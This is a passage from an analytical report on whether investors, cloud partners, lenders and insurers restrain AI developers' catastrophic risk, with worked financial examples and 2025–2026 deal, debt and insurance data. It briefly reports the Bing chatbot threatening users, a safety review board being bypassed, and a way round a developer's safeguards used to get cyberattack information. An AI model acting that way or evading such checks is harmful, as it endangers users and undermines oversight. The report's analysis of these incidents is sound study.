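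Circular financing also makes a partner's investment weaker evidence of how the partner judges risk. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that then spends the money on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar after production costs. Nvidia earns $7 billion on the chips, so it loses money overall only if its shares in the developer fall by more than 70%. The effect is smaller if the developer would have bought the chips anyway, as Anthropic might well have done, since it had more demand than capacity.

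### What the contracts reward

Partners often hold back part of their money until a developer meets a condition. The table shows the main conditions that have become public.

| Investor and developer | Money at stake | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, OpenAI (2025) | Up to $20 billion of a $40 billion investment | Restructure as a more ordinary company by the end of 2025 |
| Amazon, OpenAI (2026) | $35 billion of $50 billion | Reportedly, list its shares or reach artificial general intelligence |
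| Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Reach milestones in computing capacity |
| AMD, Anthropic (2026) | Up to $5 billion | Deploy AMD's chips |
| Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) | Cheaper terms on up to $42 billion of notes | Meet revenue conditions |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO: Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder* gives Amazon's terms with Anthropic and reports that Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board. ARY News' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) gives AMD's terms.

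SoftBank's condition worked. OpenAI restructured in time, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025. Amazon's condition for OpenAI is harder to assess because the evidence for it comes from press reports. If they are right, and Amazon hasn't since waived the condition, Altman delayed receiving as much as $35 billion from Amazon when he postponed OpenAI's listing. That is more than twice what OpenAI had raised in its autumn round by mid-November. Altman gave safety as one of his reasons for waiting, so a condition that seems unrelated to safety can still make caution expensive.

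Paying a developer for reaching general intelligence is the most troubling of these conditions because it rewards building the kind of system that people worry about losing control of. Capacity milestones are less troubling because a company can use the added chips for safety research, though few investors would expect it to.

No partner is publicly known to have made its funding conditional on a safety test, an outside audit or a working shutdown procedure. The contracts are mostly secret, so such conditions may exist. But Anthropic had to describe its important agreements in its prospectus, and press accounts of the prospectus mention capacity, revenue and usage.

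Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once depended on the same milestone. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare success early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the two companies made these payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which removed one reason to dispute whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The published terms do not specify whether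 Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI had decided to hold back.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, which had to approve the deployment of models above a certain level of capability. An investor with seats on such a board could see test results that ordinary shareholders never see, and could block a release.

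The best-known case went badly because the investor, Microsoft, was the one rushing. In late 2022 it tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

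Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch even after reports that the chatbot was behaving strangely. Microsoft released it to the public in February 2023, and the chatbot soon declared its love for a journalist and threatened other users. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing too quickly.

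OpenAI's managers didn't always respect the joint board either. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

GPT-4 was not capable of causing a catastrophe, so the harm was small. But the case shows that a partner with the right to review a model can skip the review when it wants to launch a product. Everyone on the board also came from one of the two companies, and both stood to lose something by waiting.

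### Whether partners can cut a developer off

A cloud company's strongest threat is to stop providing the service. Standard cloud contracts forbid customers from attacking other people's systems and let the provider suspend those who do. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, because of posts that encouraged violence. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after reports that it had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Cloud companies will sometimes withdraw services because of how a customer uses them, at least when the customer is small compared with OpenAI.

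OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their own contracts, and it is not public whether these contracts include the standard rules. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might reduce its computing power, raise the price or end the service. CNA reports that Anthropic's agreement with xAI was largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. When the deal became public in May 2026, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said the company reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

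This is the most explicit safety threat any supplier has made to a developer, but Musk would decide what counts as harm, and xAI competes with Anthropic. Carrying out the threat would also be costly, because Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to the Hindustan Times, or about $37 billion a year.

Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to exceed the available computing for some time, so a supplier that cut off a careless developer could probably find another customer, perhaps quickly. For the same reason, the developer would struggle to replace a large supplier. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by developing software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It also plans to lease more of its own equipment.

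Competition law gives the cloud companies another reason not to act. Anthropic told investors that its ties to the cloud companies had already attracted antitrust scrutiny. If Google cut off Anthropic over safety while selling its own Gemini models, Anthropic could argue, perhaps correctly, that Google was using safety as an excuse to harm a rival.

None of the partners is publicly known to have suspended service to OpenAI or Anthropic after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI paused some of its own work, so by then a suspension might have added little.

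### Amazon's warning to the US government

Amazon may have done more than any other partner to restrain a developer, by going to the government. In June 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's newest models with senior US officials, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jassy told officials that researchers had used one of the models, Fable 5, to obtain information for cyberattacks.

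On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models in early July after reworking their safeguards and agreeing to cooperate more closely with the government on testing before release.

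Amazon's part in this is uncertain. According to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*, the account relies on an anonymous source, and Amazon declined to confirm the conversations. An Amazon spokesperson said governments regularly ask large cloud companies for security advice, so officials may have approached Jassy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government acted only after deciding that Anthropic had not done enough to fix the problem.

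Amazon's motives are uncertain too. It lost some sales when the models went offline, which suggests genuine concern, but it also sells competing models. Anthropic argued that the method for getting around its safeguards could find only limited vulnerabilities and that other public models allowed much the same. Some experts who favour export controls thought the order was too broad because it applied even to Anthropic's British and Canadian researchers.

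If the account is right, Amazon saw a danger that most shareholders could not see, and its warning led Anthropic to change its safeguards. But the pressure on Anthropic came from a government order. Amazon is not known to have withheld money or computing power, and its warning might have changed nothing if the government had been unwilling to act.

### What partners said after the break-ins

The partners' public responses to the Hugging Face attack mostly concerned their own products. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and dozens of other companies started a safety initiative for open models, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese open model because the safeguards in leading American models blocked that use. Better open tools would help future victims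 defend themselves, but would not make OpenAI more careful. They would also give more organisations a reason to run models themselves and buy Nvidia's chips.

On 14 September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would forbid its AI models to resist correction or shutdown and require them to communicate in ways people can understand. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot" and said developers should now coordinate, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026). Microsoft had started the draft five or six months earlier, before the attack, and planned to use it in training after six weeks of public comment.

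The code is a statement of principles that covers only the models Microsoft builds itself, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* notes that the code doesn't mention the OpenAI incident. Microsoft could have made similar behaviour a condition of selling OpenAI and Anthropic models to its cloud customers, with billions of dollars of sales depending on it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already dismissed much of the concern. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories, which he thought discouraged the investment that would make AI safer. He also questioned the motives of AI executives who ask governments for regulation. Huang is right that safety work needs money and computing power. But Anthropic, which talks more about catastrophe than most developers, devoted only about 6% of its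 research computing to safety in the one week for which it reported a figure, so most additional investment would probably go to other things. Huang also earns more when developers train larger models, so his argument should be scrutinized as closely as those of the executives he criticizes.

### Why partners might still be careful

The strongest reason to expect some restraint from partners is that they resell the models. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to banks, hospitals and governments, and a serious attack carried out through a model on their platforms could drive away customers. Unlike a pension fund, they also have the staff and access to test models properly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that Microsoft's red team, which looks for flaws by attacking a system, had examined GPT-5 and judged it one of OpenAI's safest models.

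Reselling may also expose a partner to lawsuits that an ordinary shareholder would never face. Amazon can lose only what it has invested as a shareholder in Anthropic, but because it also sells Claude to its own customers, it might have to compensate victims, and it has far more money to pay them than Anthropic does. If Amazon were liable, Shavell's problem of the injurer who can't pay would be much smaller, except in the largest disasters.

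Courts have hardly begun to decide when a company that sells access to an AI model is liable for what the model does, and cloud companies will try to pass the risk back to developers by contract. If courts did hold resellers liable, Amazon would have a financial reason to refuse to sell a model that failed Amazon's tests, and the developer would lose a large part of its revenue until it fixed the problem.

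## Lenders and debt contracts as a check on risk

Lenders have more reason than shareholders or suppliers to dislike a gamble, because they receive the same payments however well the company does. They could therefore charge a developer more for taking risks, or forbid some of them in the loan contract.

### What a lender can charge

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which is worth $1,000 billion and can add 5% to its value by releasing a model sooner, has also borrowed $50 billion for a year. If the faster release goes well, shareholders gain $50 billion and the lender gains nothing. In a disaster, the lender loses the whole loan, so at a 1% chance of disaster it loses $0.5 billion on average.

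A lender who knows about the plan can ask for about one percentage point more in interest, which comes to $0.5 billion. That is a large increase for most companies, but the developer's shareholders would still gain $39.5 billion on average. The lender would have to raise the rate by about 81 percentage points to make the faster release unprofitable for them, and another lender would charge less.

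The fair spread only makes shareholders pay for the risk they would otherwise have shifted to the lender. If the lender set its rate on debt D before it knew about the plan, shareholders gain as long as p is below gV/((1 + g)V − D). If the lender charges correctly for the risk, the threshold returns to g/(1 + g), regardless of D.

| Debt (D) | Highest p shareholders accept if the rate is already fixed | Highest p if lenders charge for the risk |
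|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| $50bn | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| $500bn | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| $900bn | 33.3% | 4.8% |

Lenders who price the risk perfectly make the developer only as careful as one with no debt, whose risk threshold is still far above society's 0.45%.

A lender could block a release with a covenant that forbids it until certain tests are complete, but the lender would probably waive the covenant for a fee. It expects to lose $0.5 billion, so it might accept $1 billion, which would still leave shareholders about $39 billion ahead.

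### Who has borrowed

OpenAI and Anthropic have borrowed little from banks. OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line in October 2024 and Anthropic one of $2.5 billion in May 2025 (NBC Los Angeles, *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*). Before its listing, Anthropic was about to increase its line to $15 billion (AInauten, *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*), about 1% of the company's value at the offer price. Bank of America extended its first credit line to OpenAI, of $520 million, in July 2026 (Reuters, *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*, 2026).

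A credit line commits a bank to lend up to a limit whenever the company asks, so the bank may have to lend just as the borrower gets into trouble. Banks accept this partly because they want other business from the borrower. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both took part in Anthropic's 2025 credit line and later helped to sell its shares, which earns fees. A bank that demanded strict safety terms might have lost that work. Anthropic's convertible notes also let their holders gain if the company does well, so few of the lenders to developers are pure lenders of the kind in the example.

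Most AI-related debt belongs to companies that build data centres and rent out computing power. A typical arrangement for OpenAI, whose main supplier of computing power is the cloud company Oracle, works like this:

1. Banks lend money to a company that builds a data centre.
2. The builder leases the data centre to Oracle.
3. Oracle fills it with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI pays Oracle with money from its customers or investors.

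About 20 banks arranged a loan of roughly $18 billion for a site in New Mexico, and others were lending $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). The banks contract with the builder, so they cannot directly set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models.

Oracle owed $125.3 billion at the end of August 2026 and had signed another $288 billion of leases that were not yet on its balance sheet, according to the German report *Oracle Anleihe* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owed $46.8 billion a month later. Its net interest cost in the third quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

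SoftBank has borrowed to buy OpenAI's shares. By September 2026 it had sold nearly $15 billion of bonds that year, more than any other company with a junk rating (a grade that indicates a substantial risk of default). It had also borrowed $25 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm, according to Business Today's *SoftBank plans $11 billion junk bond sale* (2026). About 20 banks lent it another $11.87 billion that month, with no apparent difficulty, while AI executives were calling for a slower pace (Huang, 2026, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*).

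Estimates of all AI-related debt issued in 2026 range from more than $500 billion to more than $700 billion, depending on what analysts count. Bank of America expects $685 billion in 2027, including private loans, and $531 billion in 2028, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or bond buyers, is the hardest kind of debt for outsiders to observe. In 2023 the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured by its Nvidia chips. In January 2026 economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that private lenders had more than $200 billion in loans to AI-related companies. A fund that makes a whole loan can study the borrower closely and write strict covenants. But these loans rarely trade, so outsiders can't watch their prices for signs that lenders are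 worried.

### What moved the price of AI debt

Credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default, show most clearly what creditors fear. A price of 385 basis points means that protection on $10 million of debt costs $385,000 a year. The table shows some peak prices for five-year protection.

| Date | Borrower | Price in basis points | What analysts and reporters blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
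| 25 Nov 2025 | Oracle | 125 | Heavy borrowing; banks insuring their data-centre loans |
| 16 Sep 2026 | SoftBank | 384.6 | OpenAI's postponed listing; rising funding costs |
| 5 Nov 2026 | CoreWeave | More than 1,289 | Possible obstacles to new data centres |
| 6 Nov 2026 | SoftBank | 466 | Doubts about AI profits; the US midterm elections |
| 26 Nov 2026 | SoftBank | 534.6 | Fear that AI investments would pay off too slowly |
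| 4 Dec 2026 | Oracle | 384.9 | OpenAI's reported revenue shortfall |

None of these peaks followed news of a dangerous model. On 4 December the price of Oracle's five-year credit default swaps rose by 21 basis points to a record after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target by nearly 20%, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. An earlier high, in August, followed S&P's cut to Oracle's credit rating (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Кредитный риск Oracle вырос до максимума почти 18 лет*).

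Creditors may even have penalised caution. Sharon Chen, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, linked SoftBank's higher costs in September to its longer wait to sell OpenAI shares (李, *OpenAI IPO年内无望，软银变现窗口或再延后，五年期CDS飙至三年新高*). Altman had given safety as one of several reasons for delaying the IPO, and SoftBank was also taking on more debt, so the higher costs can't be attributed to safety alone. But creditors who rely on OpenAI's money reaching SoftBank or Oracle lose from a delay whatever the reason for it. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra contributed to OpenAI's missed target, that safety decision also made Oracle's debt more expensive.

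Safety news could most plausibly affect these prices through politics. Goldman Sachs estimated in November that local bans could affect 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, and the summer's break-ins may have added to public hostility. But a ban would hurt every builder in the area, including those whose customers were careful.

Creditors distinguish between borrowers on financial grounds. Over the three months to early December, the median spread on CoreWeave's bonds rose by 557 basis points, compared with 178 for Oracle and only 18 for the large cloud companies. Among five chipmakers, Broadcom had the highest spread, partly because it had guaranteed Anthropic's leases (*Oracle Anleihe*). Broadcom's spread is the closest bond-market measure of the risk that Anthropic can't pay.

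Credit default swap prices overstate the chance of default, because sellers of protection want a profit for bearing the risk. A spread of 457.5 basis points implies a 7.6% chance of default each year, or about a third over five years, if creditors lose 60% in a default. Bridge reports a similar figure of 30.6% for SoftBank in *SoftBank credit risk jumps to 4-year high*.

The price of Oracle's credit default swaps also reflects demand from traders with little interest in Oracle itself. Trading in the swaps rose to about $5 billion over seven weeks in autumn 2025, from a little over $200 million in the same period a year earlier, as traders used them to bet against the AI boom in general (Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*). Banks that had financed data centres for Oracle also bought protection.

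Even so, creditors seem to have noticed trouble at CoreWeave before shareholders did. By 14 October its 2032 bonds had fallen from 100 cents on the dollar to 75, and its shares fell 48% between then and 20 November. The next Monday the shares jumped 22% on Jensen Huang's comeback at Nvidia, yet two days later the price of default protection was 1,314 basis points. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* says the two markets differed because shareholders hope for growth while creditors want to know whether the company can make its payments. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, but it matches what the theory predicts.

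### What the contracts require

SoftBank's $10 billion loan against its OpenAI shares is a rare case where the press has reported a term tied to a frontier developer's value. According to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*, SoftBank must post cash or repay early under certain conditions, such as a sharp fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares.

The exact threshold is not public, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the shares behind the loan are worth $30 billion and the loan may not exceed 40% of their value. If the shares fall to $20 billion, the limit drops to $8 billion and SoftBank has to find $2 billion in cash, perhaps by selling other investments. The term gives SoftBank a strong reason to protect OpenAI's valuation, which could be hurt by an accident but also by a long pause or a cancelled product.

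Banks didn't want to lend to SoftBank against its OpenAI shares alone. An earlier version of the loan stalled, and talks resumed only after SoftBank offered to guarantee repayment itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The lenders got the better terms they demanded, but the guarantee also lets them worry less about OpenAI, because SoftBank has to repay them even if the shares become worthless.

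Corporate credit agreements commonly require the borrower to obey the law, report serious lawsuits and keep its debt within limits. If the borrower breaks these promises, lenders can refuse further money or demand repayment. A safety failure could trigger such terms, for example if a government ordered a developer to withdraw its main product and the lost sales made repayment doubtful. The legal or financial damage would have to come first, so a developer that narrowly avoided an accident and told nobody would probably not breach them.

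No lender to OpenAI, Anthropic, Oracle, CoreWeave or SoftBank has publicly described a term that depends on model tests, safety incidents or compliance with AI rules. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the public accounts are mostly company announcements and press summaries, which give a few main terms from contracts that can run to hundreds of pages. Lenders could write such a term, since some loans already charge a lower rate if the borrower meets an environmental target. But that discount is usually a few basis points, and five basis points on a $15 billion credit line would be worth $7.5 million a year, which a developer would hardly notice.

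Buyers of $18 billion of Oracle's notes have sued, claiming that the company hid its plans to borrow more and its dependence on OpenAI. On 2 December a New York court refused to dismiss the case (*Oracle Anleihen*). A victory for the buyers would give companies a reason to tell bondholders more about their finances, but the claim does not concern the safety of OpenAI's models.

Collateral can make lenders less concerned about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer that owes a lender $50 billion causes $1,000 billion of harm and has $60 billion of cash and equipment left. If the loan is unsecured, the lender shares the $60 billion with the victims in proportion to what each is owed, and gets back less than $3 billion. If the lender holds the cash and equipment as collateral, it collects its full $50 billion first, which leaves $10 billion for the victims. A secured lender would therefore have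 little reason to charge more interest for the risk of such a disaster.

Collateral would protect lenders less if it consisted of AI chips, whose price would fall if governments restricted AI after a disaster. Lenders who financed chips might therefore care more about a catastrophe than lenders whose collateral was cash or land. But they can ask someone else to cover a fall in resale value, as the financiers of Anthropic's equipment did with Broadcom.

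### How debt can push a developer to hurry

Delaying a product reduces a company's revenue for a while, which may cause it to default if it has large fixed payments. Anthropic warned investors about this danger because its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

Suppose a developer has $70 billion of yearly revenue and $60 billion of fixed payments. If it holds back a model for safety reasons and revenue falls by 10%, it still has $3 billion to spare. If revenue falls by 20%, it is $4 billion short and needs savings or new money. Debt agreements often let one group of lenders demand repayment when the company defaults on another, so a modest shortfall can become much larger. Managers at risk of default would find it hard to keep a profitable model off the market because of a small chance of disaster.

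Shareholders' incentives also get worse as debt grows, as the table at the start of this section shows. No frontier developer owes enough for this to matter much, and Anthropic had enough cash in June 2026 to afford a delay.

CoreWeave has much less financial slack, since it has to repay $4.4 billion by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern*. It doesn't decide when its customers release models, but it needs them to keep paying and has little reason to offer them easier terms if they pause. Lenders' demands can therefore affect a developer through its suppliers, even if the developer has borrowed almost nothing.

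Debt can also slow the whole industry. At the end of October Oracle set a limit on new financing through its 2030 fiscal year, and it reached the limit within days by selling $20 billion of shares and bonds, half of it bonds paying between 7% and 8.65% a year. If Oracle keeps to the limit, it can't build data centres as quickly, and its customers will have less computing power to train larger models. Creditors worried about their money could therefore give society more time to prepare for dangerous models. But they would slow careful and careless developers alike, and a shortage of computing power might tempt developers to cut safety research first.

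### What rating agencies and central banks warn about

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, so they look at business risks. Moody's warned in September 2025 that Oracle's $300 billion of new AI contracts depended on a small number of customers. S&P now rates Oracle BBB-, one step above junk. Many bond funds can't hold junk debt, so another cut could force them to sell Oracle's bonds. Rating agencies therefore have influence over a company like Oracle, which can avoid a cut by borrowing less. An agency could also lower a developer's rating for poor safety controls, but it would need some way to judge them, and the developers' own tests are unreliable.

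Central banks worry about losses that could spread through the financial system. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that AI companies' high valuations could be threatened by shortages of power, data or materials, or by research breakthroughs that reduce the need for infrastructure. In December it said that spending on AI infrastructure might exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. With that much borrowing, a sharp fall in AI share prices could cause losses for lenders.

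Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that private lenders charged AI companies about the same spreads as other borrowers, although share prices implied extraordinary growth. The economists wrote that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. Spreads have since widened a great deal, so it may have been the lenders who were wrong.

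In April 2025, the Bank of England also discussed attackers using AI against banks' computer systems, a separate threat from the loan losses described in the later warnings. If a developer's model caused a large cyberattack, a bank could suffer the attack and also lose money it had lent to the developer or its suppliers. A bank exposed to both risks would have more reason than most lenders to ask about safety.

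### The dispute over a state backstop

Lenders would care less about any of these risks if they expected the government to repay them. Whether it would do so became a public question in November 2025, when OpenAI had promised to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing power and energy. Its revenue that year was just over $20 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Microsoft's $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI's debt, explained*.

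On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private-equity firms and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She said a government "backstop" would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against the same assets. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that using the word had confused the point.

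David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. But nine days before Friar's remarks, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to consider loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in its supply chain.

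Friar was right that a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper, but it would also weaken lenders' discipline, as it did at large banks. If lenders thought a rescue was as likely as Berndt and colleagues estimated for those banks, the $500 million charge in the opening example would fall to $65 million.

Altman also said, in a less noticed remark on a podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen released the same week, that he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". He later explained that he was referring to disasters too large for anyone else to deal with, such as a huge cyberattack run with AI, and said the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

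Even a government that only wanted to help the victims could end up protecting lenders. In the collateral example, if the government paid the victims and didn't try to recover the money, the unsecured lender would get all $50 billion back instead of less than $3 billion. The Japanese state's loans to Tepco after Fukushima similarly protected the company's bondholders.

Sacks's argument works best for a single developer that runs out of money, because its customers could move to a rival. After a serious accident, governments might restrict every developer, and companies that had borrowed to build data centres would struggle to repay their loans. A government might then support lenders to protect the banking system, even if it let the developer fail.

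Creditors don't seem to expect a rescue if a borrower gets into ordinary business trouble. Default protection costs almost 4% a year for Oracle, more than 5% for SoftBank and about 13% for CoreWeave, which would be hard to explain if they did. It is much harder to infer whether they expect a rescue after a catastrophe, because the chance of one is probably too small, and these borrowers too far removed from it, to show in prices that already reflect so much concern about bankruptcy.

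## Instruments that would make investors bear catastrophe losses

Lenders, shareholders and suppliers would care more about a developer's conduct if they had to pay for the harm it does to strangers. Legal scholars, economists and insurers have proposed several ways to make them pay, including compulsory insurance and bonds that lose their value after a disaster. Insurance is the most familiar, and insurers charge for a risk before anything goes wrong.

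### The insurance that developers can buy

Anthropic doubted that the insurance industry could cover a catastrophe and warned investors that it might be unable to insure certain AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The insurance cover on sale in 2026 is small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, head of the British AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors but found only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 0.003% of the $10,000 billion of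 harm in the worked example. OpenAI was therefore considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits. Investors would then bear the loss, but only up to the amount they had already invested.

Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American insurers use, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and AIG told one regulator that it had no immediate plans to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, said it would advise clients to switch insurers if theirs imposed an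 exclusion.

Insurers worry that many claims could arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But if a fault in one widely used model cost 2,000 insured companies $5 million each, insurers would owe $10 billion.

These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. They might indirectly increase the pressure on developers, because a business that can't insure its use of a model has more reason to ask the developer to promise compensation. A victim's own insurance may still pay. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, concludes that an ordinary cyber policy may well cover a company that suffers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but that the developer's policy wouldn't automatically cover its liability for the attack. The developer's investors lose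 nothing if the victim's insurer pays and can't recover the money from the developer.

### Compulsory cover

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that the law require AI developers to carry insurance, as it does for owners of nuclear plants. The developer alone in the supply chain would be liable, up to a fixed cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims would not need to prove negligence. Gabriel Weil also recommends compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

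One reason to make insurance compulsory is that developers disagree about how dangerous a new model is, and the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first. An insurer with its own estimate would charge that developer more than the developer thinks fair. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, add that insurers have often made new technologies safer. American insurers funded the laboratory that tested early electrical goods, and in 1959 they set up an institute that later rated how well cars protect people in a crash. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the argument, but the historical examples are accurate. Those improvements took many years and many accidents, though, and AI developers may not have that much time or that many accidents to learn from.

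The worked example shows how much cover would be needed to change a developer's decision. Suppose shareholders have to bear an extra amount L of the harm, either by paying it after a disaster or by paying an insurer a fair premium of pL beforehand. They gain from the faster release only if (1 − p)(1 + g)V − pL is more than V, so the highest chance of disaster they will accept is

p = gV / ((1 + g)V + L).

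With V at $1,000 billion and g at 5%, this gives:

| Added liability (L) | Highest p shareholders accept |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| $10bn | 4.7% |
| $500bn | 3.2% |
| $1,000bn | 2.4% |
| $3,950bn | 1.0% |
| $10,000bn (all the harm) | 0.45% |

A liability of $500 billion lowers the added chance of disaster needed to deter a release only from 4.8% to 3.2%. Deterring a release that adds a 1% chance would take a liability of about $3,950 billion, nearly four times the value of the company. No insurer could cover even a small fraction of this. The American nuclear scheme also provides far less. Each plant owner carries about $500 million of private cover, and after a larger accident every owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. The total is about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what Japan's government expected Fukushima to cost.

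Trout's proposal therefore depends mainly on what insurers would do to avoid paying. They could inspect the developer, model the risks and refuse cover until it fixed a problem. If they didn't, insurance could make matters worse. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of an ordinary accident costing $100 billion lowered the shareholders' threshold to 2.9%. If an insurer covered half of that cost at a premium that didn't depend on the developer's conduct, the threshold would rise to 3.8%.

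### Developers that insure one another

Rival developers may be better able than an outside insurer to judge whether a company is being careless. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers insure one another against catastrophe through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a financial reason to insist that the others test their models properly. American nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident, when they founded an institute that inspects their plants.

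An article in Lawfare proposes a harsher version, in which the other frontier developers would owe whatever a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused. That developer's own shareholders would be no more cautious, because they would already lose everything in such a catastrophe. But if five developers were each worth $1,000 billion and a disaster at one would ruin them all, an investor who owned equal shares in all five would accept the faster release only if p were below about 1%. Alphabet, with its stake in Anthropic, would come closest to this position.

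Under the proposal, one reckless competitor could bankrupt a careful developer. Developers would also need to see one another's test results and perhaps agree to delay a release, which competition law may forbid. Senator Josh Hawley has opposed exempting them from it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

Some in the industry want the US government to cover losses beyond what private insurers can pay. A free guarantee would help victims but weaken developers' incentive to be careful, much as expected rescues did at large banks. The government could charge for the guarantee instead. A fair price for covering the faster release in the example would be 1% of $10,000 billion, or $100 billion, which would easily deter the release. But an official who put the risk at 0.1% would charge only $10 billion, and shareholders would still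 gain from the release.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

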